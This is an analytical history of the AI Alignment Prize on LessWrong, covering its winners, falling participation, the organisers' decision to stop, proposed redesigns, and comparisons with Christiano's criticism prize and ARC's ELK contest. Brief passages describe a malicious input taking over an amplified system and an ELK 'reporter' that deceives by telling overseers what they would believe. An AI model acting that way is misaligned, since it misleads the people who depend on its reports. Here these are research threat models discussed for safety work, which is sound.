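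All of this evidence comes from a handful of people, while the four rounds drew about a hundred entries. These people chose to comment under announcements about the prize, so they were probably more interested in it than the average LessWrong reader, and someone who had ignored it had little reason to say so. Their statements are good evidence that the prize affected some people, and of how it did, but they don't establish what share of the entries it caused.

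There is also no comparison group. Counting alignment posts before and after November 2017 wouldn't isolate the prize's effect, because LessWrong was relaunching at the time and funding for AI safety was growing. A commenter, apparently Turner, suggested surveying the applicants, since his own experience might not be typical. A survey would still have relied on people's own accounts, but it would have included entrants who never commented. The organisers don't seem to have run one.

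### Who won

The judges gave 17 awards to 14 people. Two of the awards went to pairs of authors. LessWrong's page on the prize gives the total as $50,000, but the amounts it lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000.

| Winner | Rounds won | Affiliation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | One, two, four | MIRI (research fellow) |
| Vanessa Kosoy | One, two, three | MIRI (associate) |
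| Alexander Turner | Three, four | Student |
| Tobias Baumann | One | Foundational Research Institute |
| Caspar Oesterheld | One | Foundational Research Institute |
| Alex Mennen | One | None |
| John Maxwell | One | None |
| Tom Everitt | Two | Australian National University and DeepMind |
| Marcus Hutter | Two | Australian National University |
| Stuart Armstrong | Two | Future of Humanity Institute; also a MIRI associate |
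| Alex Zhu | Two | None |
| Abram Demski | Four | Not given in the announcement |
| Ryan Carey | Four | Not given in the announcement |
| Wei Dai | Four | Not given in the announcement |

The distinction between fellows and associates comes from MIRI's newsletter after the second round. In the first two rounds, people without an affiliation won three of the 11 awards, but only $5,000 of the $30,000 in prize money.

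In January 2019, someone who worked on LessWrong counted 16 awards (there were 17) and wrote that, as far as they could see, no winner had a full-time project other than alignment. They thought each winner had either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention for the prize. They had not entered because they had a job and expected a winning entry to take them about a month. They suggested smaller prizes for good efforts that didn't succeed.

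Turner replied that during round three he had been researching computational molecule design and finishing his coursework, and had worked on whitelisting in his spare time. He had no research funding during the school year and worked part of the time as a teaching assistant. Asked how much attention he had given to whitelisting, he said five to ten hours a week, plus time spent thinking about it on walks, in the shower and during dull classes. It had been the main idea on his mind, on and off, for a few months.

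The claim is therefore wrong about at least one winner, unless "full attention" is read very loosely. The estimate of a month's work is more accurate. If "a few months" means twelve weeks, Turner spent 60 to 120 hours on whitelisting. The post on clinginess took another 13 hours, about five to find the solution (he started on a flight), three to formalise it and five to make it look nice. He had expected the problem to be worth his entire summer. His total of 73 to 133 hours, which he didn't have to take off work, is somewhat less than a full-time month of about 160 hours.

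Turner didn't credit the prize with either post. He had developed whitelisting for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and extended it as his final project for a statistics course. He wrote his post on clinginess in response to criticism from Abram.

The two winners who most clearly said the prize had mattered were both connected with MIRI, while Turner, a student without research funding, gave other reasons for his work. Affiliation is therefore a poor guide to whether a prize caused a piece of work. An institute may pay a researcher to think about a problem without getting them to finish a draft or explain to outsiders why the problem matters.

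One proposal in the 2019 thread was to split the prize in two. One part would aim to raise the prestige of the field. The other would support people who couldn't otherwise get funding, and the organisers would deduct any salary, grants or other prizes the author had already received for the work. If they valued a piece at $7,500 and its author had written it on $5,000 of salary, they would pay $2,500. Judges can check a salary more easily than a motive, so authors would have less room for the exaggeration that Christiano feared. But if MIRI was already paying Garrabrant to work on his draft, this second prize would have given him little reason to finish it.

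### How long a prize needs

The April 2018 objection came up again when the prize ended. One reader felt that after the first round the prize had become a reward for the best recent alignment work, and that the winners were mostly people of some standing who would have done the work anyway. The reader had lost interest in entering and had forgotten about the prize until the last announcement.

Another reader agreed that paying such people was, on its own, a waste of money, but thought it could bring benefits later. A few researchers may produce most of the valuable work in a field, and others who could match them would need time, perhaps more than a year, to notice that the money kept coming and to improve enough to compete. Expecting important new work within about six months would mean believing that alignment was quite tractable and that many people could advance it. The reader wanted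 sponsors to commit in advance to running a prize for a long time, so that people would start on ideas that take half a year to work out, but admitted that this would require a lot of trust as well as money.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev had promised further prizes only if the first succeeded, and after that they announced one round at a time, so nobody starting a year-long project in 2018 could count on a prize at the end. The four rounds are therefore a weak test of what a lasting prize would do, though they show what this one achieved in 14 months. At Christiano's 2017 rate for grants, the $60,000 would have paid for six months of full-time research. Kosoy's essay and Garrabrant's posts might be worth six months of research, especially if the later posts count. But this comparison leaves out the judges' time and the money's effect on the other winners, most of whom didn't say what they would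 have done without it.

In *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) revives the argument for paying after the fact, proposing to reward the safety research that turns out to have made the most progress so that funders pay only for work that proved valuable. He thinks prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, because otherwise a funder could pay the obvious candidate in advance. By that standard, the AI Alignment Prize became less suitable as it went on. Five of the 11 awards after the first round, worth $28,500 of the $45,000, went to a previous winner or a pair that included one. By the spring of 2018, a funder could reasonably have offered Garrabrant or Kosoy a grant, but Turner would have been much harder to identify before he entered.

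## Falling participation and the decision to stop

Each round of the prize drew fewer entries than the one before, but the judges paid out the most in the last round.

| Round | Entries | Awards | Paid | Paid per entry | Share of entries that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | About $375 | About 15% |
| Two | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 | 14% |
| Three | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 | 17% |
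| Four | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 40% |

The payments add up to $60,000. The $50,000 total on LessWrong's page would be right only if round four had paid its $10,000 minimum.

The entry counts may not all measure the same thing. The round three figure counts participants, and in round four the organisers asked each participant for a single entry. In the earlier rounds, some people sent several pieces. The organisers told Garrabrant, in the comments under Mowshowitz and colleagues' announcement, that they accepted his four posts as one entry, so they may have counted other people's work in the same way. If they instead counted every piece, and people sent two on average, round two had only 18 or 19 participants, and the fall to 12 would be about a third instead of two thirds. Between rounds three and four, where the counts are easiest to compare, the number of participants fell by only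 two, although round four was open for more than twice as long.

### Slepnev's reasons

In January 2019 Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work, but participation was slowing and the prize wasn't worth continuing "in its current form". When several readers asked why, Slepnev eventually answered that cancelling had been his suggestion and the others had agreed. His main reason was that a project that wasn't growing was not fun to work on, even for an important cause. He could either end the prize or change it to make it grow, and he had no good ideas for changes. He said he couldn't speak for the others.

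That is a good reason to stop running a prize, but it isn't evidence that the prize had stopped working. The average award rose from $2,500 in round one to $5,000 in rounds three and four. In round four the judges paid twice the $10,000 minimum, so they apparently valued those ten entries more than the 40 or so in round one. They may also have been more generous because they knew they were about to stop. The last round was a success if the organisers mainly wanted good research, but they had more reason to worry if they wanted to bring new people into the field.

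One reader thought the organisers were giving up too soon. The reader argued that four rounds were not much data, and that the number of entries should level off somewhere above zero, because each entrant would have a better chance of winning as it fell. If a round ever produced nothing worth a prize, the reader reasoned, the organisers could cancel then and lose very little.

Suppose people enter if they expect to win at least $1,000 on average. With a $10,000 pool, the number of entries should settle at about ten. If 20 people entered, average winnings would be $500 and some would drop out the next time. If five entered, the average would be $2,000 and others would join.

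Slepnev replied that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was a stronger incentive, and that fewer entries would make the prize less prestigious and so reduce entries in the next round. In the example, if winning became less of an honour and people therefore wanted $2,000 on average, entries would settle at five. That would further reduce the prize's prestige, and entries could fall again.

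The figures don't show which of them was right. A fall from 12 to 10 looks like levelling off, and the reader thought the last two rounds were a reasonable steady state for a prize of this size. But people had more than five months to enter round four, and the average payment in round three had been twice that in round two. If better odds were going to bring people back, some should have returned by then. The much larger payments in round four couldn't attract anyone, because the organisers announced them in the same post that ended the prize.

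### Explanations for the decline

Slepnev's first explanation was that the prize offered little money and little prestige. The same reader pointed out that this didn't explain why participation had fallen. Entries fell slightly after round one even though the minimum pool doubled, then fell by two thirds while the pool stayed the same. Too little money might explain why only about 40 people entered in the first place, but not why most of them stopped. Low prestige doesn't explain the decline either, unless the prize became less prestigious over time. Its second list of winners, which included a DeepMind researcher and the inventor of AIXI, should have made it more prestigious.

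His second explanation was that novelty had attracted many people to the first couple of rounds. Novelty should wear off fastest after the first round, but round two had nearly as many entries, perhaps because the larger pool and extra publicity made up for it. People may also have been using up old ideas. Garrabrant had a partly written draft when the prize opened, and another first-round entrant had been thinking about an idea for months. A stock of such ideas could have lasted two rounds and then run low. This would fit the timing of the drop, but nobody in the thread said it had happened to them.

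The commenter who had felt discouraged in round two thought that other newcomers had too, because the winning entries seemed more polished than anything they could hope to produce. This explanation fits the figures best. The big drop in participation came right after the second round's results, in which a 67-page paper took first prize and the only unaffiliated winner received the smallest award. By then, at least 66 entries had won nothing. If most of those entrants didn't return and few newcomers replaced them, that would explain the low participation in round three.

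A related suggestion was that people didn't want to compete with experienced researchers who already had funding. This is hard to separate from the previous suggestion, because funded professionals are also likely to submit more polished entries. Under either explanation, amateurs would leave and professionals would stay. A list of all the entries would have made this easy to check, but the organisers never published one.

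LessWrong's page mentions the organisers' time as another bottleneck. This seems to come from a comment by someone close to the prize, who still considered it a good use of money and thought its main demand was on people's time. A reader asked whether that meant the judges' time, the commenter's own or the participants', and got no answer. Reading must have taken less time as entries fell, so a heavier reading load can't be why the organisers stopped. But publicity and feedback take effort however many people enter, and both may have attracted entrants. If the organisers were putting less effort into them by the summer of 2018, that would help to explain the drop in entries. The only sign that they were came after the decision, when a reader was puzzled by how little all three organisers had engaged with people's questions and suggestions.

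Discouragement and fading novelty could account for most of the decline. Both would have been hard to fix with a somewhat larger prize pool, which may be why Slepnev had no good ideas for reversing it.

### Proposed redesigns

Readers suggested many changes. The simplest was to accept nominations, so that authors wouldn't have to submit their own work. This would have helped people who had forgotten about the prize or thought their posts weren't good enough. It would also have given the judges more to read, and would probably have brought in even more work that people had done for other reasons.

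Another proposal, from a reader, was to drop the fixed rounds and pay whenever someone produced an advance that met a subjective standard. The reader thought prizes might work once they together paid enough for a productive safety researcher to live on. Slepnev had said that people wouldn't work for a chance of money unless the sum was "stupidly large", which would cause other problems. The reader asked whether a living income would count as stupidly large, and what the problems were. Elsewhere in the thread, Slepnev guessed that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries.

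At Christiano's 2017 grant rate of $10,000 a month, one researcher would need $120,000 a year in winnings, twice what the prize paid out in total. Sponsors would need $1.2 million a year to support ten people this way, and probably more, because people usually want extra pay when their income is uncertain.

The proposal to split the prize into one part for prestige and another for people without funding included rolling awards for the second part. The organisers could raise or lower the standard for these awards depending on their budget and the quality of the entries. The reader who had asked for an advance commitment didn't specify a length. Another reader suggested holding the prize about once every two years, which would leave time for substantial work and take less of the organisers' time, but would also make people more likely to forget about it.

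Slepnev came to doubt that a competition was the right format. After reading how Turner and others had started, he wrote that the money would do more good if it brought in new people, and that beginners needed "gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes". He suggested something closer to a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Another commenter thought that AI safety camps, where newcomers work on projects together, had been significantly more effective than the prize.

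The discussion then turned to rewarding mentors, with one idea being a smaller prize for anyone who had given a newcomer substantial help with an entry. In another version, each person could win a flat prize of a few thousand dollars only once, but could then earn a slightly smaller amount each time someone they had mentored won. The proposer recognized that people might name a friend as their mentor.

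One commenter made the more basic objection that money wouldn't produce more mentors. Senior researchers were already the field's scarcest resource, and mentoring took time away from their research and from evaluating grants. The commenter preferred to make better use of existing mentors, for example by having them teach teams instead of individuals. Newcomers could also learn from one another, from better introductory materials, and from people in other fields who could teach them how to do research. Someone, apparently Kosoy, offered about four hours a week to people interested in the learning-theoretic agenda but didn't know how to reach them. Others encouraged this person to write a post.

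Mowshowitz planned to write up what he had learned and asked people to pester him if he hadn't done so within a month, which they did. Some time later, a reader looked through his posts since January, found nothing resembling the write-up, and asked whether he had published it. Nobody answered except to remind him again. He seems never to have published it, so most of what is known about the organisers' thinking comes from Slepnev's comments.

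### Christiano's prize for criticism

While round two was open, Christiano ran a smaller contest of his own. In *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018), he offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach to alignment, *iterated amplification*, was doomed. In this approach, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI assistant, developers train a new assistant to do as well as that whole team, and the person then works with copies of the new one.

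The rules were even looser than those of the alignment prize. Entrants could submit work they had already published, and Christiano did not promise that his decisions would be defensible. But he was much more specific about what he wanted. He listed several ways the approach might fail. For example, some tasks might be too big to learn safely from a person and also impossible to split up safely. He was most interested in criticism that raised a problem and showed that the natural ways to fix it also failed.

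Wei Dai won $5,000 for a post and discussion about how hard it would be for a system to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for one point in a comment. Christiano had hoped to make the system hard to corrupt by showing each copy of the assistant only a little information. Langlois argued that the copies might together be able to carry out any computation, in which case a malicious input could act as a program and take over the whole system without corrupting any single copy. The user William_S won $2,000 for clearly explaining a known constraint on the design.

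Christiano said the contest had clarified his thinking and shown him where he needed to explain his research better. He had a question of his own and could use the answers immediately, whereas the alignment prize rewarded whatever its judges found valuable. Entering his contest could also take much less work. Langlois's point fits into a few paragraphs, while Turner spent at least 73 hours on the posts that won him $2,500. The contest probably didn't take many entrants from the larger prize, since Christiano encouraged people to enter both and his contest closed five days after the prize's third round opened.

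### The ELK contest

Christiano returned to prizes in 2022 through the Alignment Research Center, which he had founded by then. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas about *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows.

In the centre's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It can predict what the camera will show, but a thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe when it is gone. The designers want to train a "reporter" that uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions truthfully. They can check its answers only in cases that people fully understand. A reporter that gives the answers a person watching the video would believe does just as well in those cases, but its answers are wrong once someone has tampered with the camera.

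A proposal could win $5,000 without solving the problem if it dealt with every counterexample the centre had already described. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers were sensitive to what was really happening, because a stolen diamond and a safe one can look identical on camera. But a dishonest reporter could use the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fitted the video, so its answers would also vary without being true. The centre had already listed this weakness, so the best of these proposals received only honourable mentions.

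The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. Metaculus' *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022) records that forecasters had put the chance at 31 per cent.

The ELK contest paid about 18 times as much as round one of the alignment prize and drew about five times as many entries. About 28 per cent of the proposals earned money, and the centre was surprised by their number and quality, so a much larger sum doesn't necessarily attract mostly bad entries, which Slepnev had feared it would. The average payment was about $1,400 per proposal, less than in round four. That average can't have motivated entrants, because nobody knew it in advance, but they did know that any proposal over the bar would earn at least $5,000,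 however many others succeeded. In the alignment prize, entrants competed for a limited number of places.

By 2022 the field was also larger, and the contest had an organisation behind it and a prominent advocate in Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who sat on the centre's board. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky (2022) explained that the contest was mostly a way to find people to hire. He warned that most entrants would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. But he thought the problem was unusually easy to start on, because people could study examples of earlier attempts and had only to propose one more move, even if it failed. The organisers also invited naive questions, and would look at a rough outline and say whether it might qualify or was unlikely to.

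These features would have answered several complaints about the alignment prize. Raemon had found its brief too vague, and people had wanted examples and smaller rewards for good attempts. Entrants in the ELK contest could also see the first results before the final deadline. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 for eight of the 25 people who had entered by 14 January. Karnofsky would have received $15,000 if he hadn't been on the board, which suggests that people who weren't alignment researchers could do well.

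Alignment Research Center admitted that judging the larger contest still involved many fuzzy decisions, slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves, and no doubt plenty of mistakes, which it didn't have time to correct. Most proposals took approaches it had already considered. That was acceptable in a contest meant to find and train people, but a funder who wanted only new ideas would have got much less for the money.

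### Later evidence on prizes

Two contests in 2023 also drew more than 100 entries each. *Winners of AI alignment awards research contest* reports 118 submissions, of which seven won $5,000 to $16,000 and five received honorary mentions of $1,000. Schukraft (2023) announced the winners of Open Philanthropy's contest for essays that might change its views on AI, which had 135 submissions and prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. People were therefore still interested in such contests after 2018. But both contests were new, as the ELK contest had been, so none of the three shows whether a larger prize would have kept people entering for four rounds.

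A closer comparison is the Effective Altruism Forum's regular prize for good posts, which cost roughly $20,000 a year. *How should we run the EA Forum Prize?* (2020) announced that the prize might not continue in its existing form after June 2020 and asked readers how to restructure it. Some users had found it valuable or motivating, but fewer than its organiser had hoped. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that it is hard to keep people interested in a modest, recurring prize for writing.

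In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, considered whether someone should offer tens of millions of dollars or more for solving problems in alignment. The author spent about 16 hours on the study and called it very preliminary. The study found only a weak link between the size of a cash prize and its prestige or visibility, which supports Slepnev's view that more money would add little prestige. The author recommended respected sponsors, judging that outsiders could trust, and a question with a clear test of success, and thought that "These five alignment researchers liked it" was unlikely to persuade an outsider to put in the work. The alignment prize chose its winners in a similar way, with only two or three judges.

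Successful prizes have often been for engineering problems where people can see whether a solution works, such as finding longitude at sea, for which Britain offered rewards. But Rethink Priorities cites research by the economic historian Zorina Khan suggesting that many famous prizes achieved less than people commonly believe.

The study also estimated that, in its middle scenario, a $100 million prize would attract about 175,000 hours of research, at roughly $570 an hour. The AI Alignment Prize probably cost far less per hour. If its roughly 100 entries took 50 hours each, which is a guess, it paid about $12 an hour. Entrants would have done some of the work anyway, but even if only one hour in ten was extra, the prize cost about $120 per extra hour. Prizes can be this cheap because most entrants are paid nothing, which also gives them a good reason not to enter again.

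Prizes can also have benefits that can't be measured in hours. A commenter on *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk* pointed out that a prize can draw attention to a particular concept and so help people coordinate. The first prize for "Goodhart Taxonomy" may have done this, although the post might have become well known without the prize.

In 2026 OscarD was optimistic about prizes for some kinds of safety work but not about a detailed technical prize for alignment, because nobody can yet specify what a solution should look like and people would exploit a badly written target. A panel of experts could judge the work instead, but that takes a lot of their time, and entrants may learn to write what the panel likes. He thought the best candidates were problems with a clear test, such as making devices that let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. He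 also warned that competitors have a reason to keep early results secret and may duplicate one another's work, and suggested paying for partial results on condition that people share them. Shipman had asked for something similar in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize.

Austin, a commenter on OscarD's essay, was "a bit more bearish" on essay prizes than on other kinds. Austin thought that people who like prizes overestimate the importance of a large prize fund and underestimate the work of finding potential entrants, giving them fast feedback and making it easy to take part. Austin considered the book review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten very good at finding talented writers, and some much better-paid essay prizes disappointing. Mowshowitz and Slepnev had given feedback, but they never had a list of people to approach, which Raemon had suggested in 2017.

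Austin liked the idea of a "Nobel prize for ai safety", in which a trusted panel would honour the best work of each year and prestige would be the main reward. This closely resembles one half of the split prize that a reader had proposed in 2019. Slepnev had objected to that proposal that prestige is hard to offer unless you already have some. Another commenter, Chris Leong, replied to Austin that money can help build prestige.
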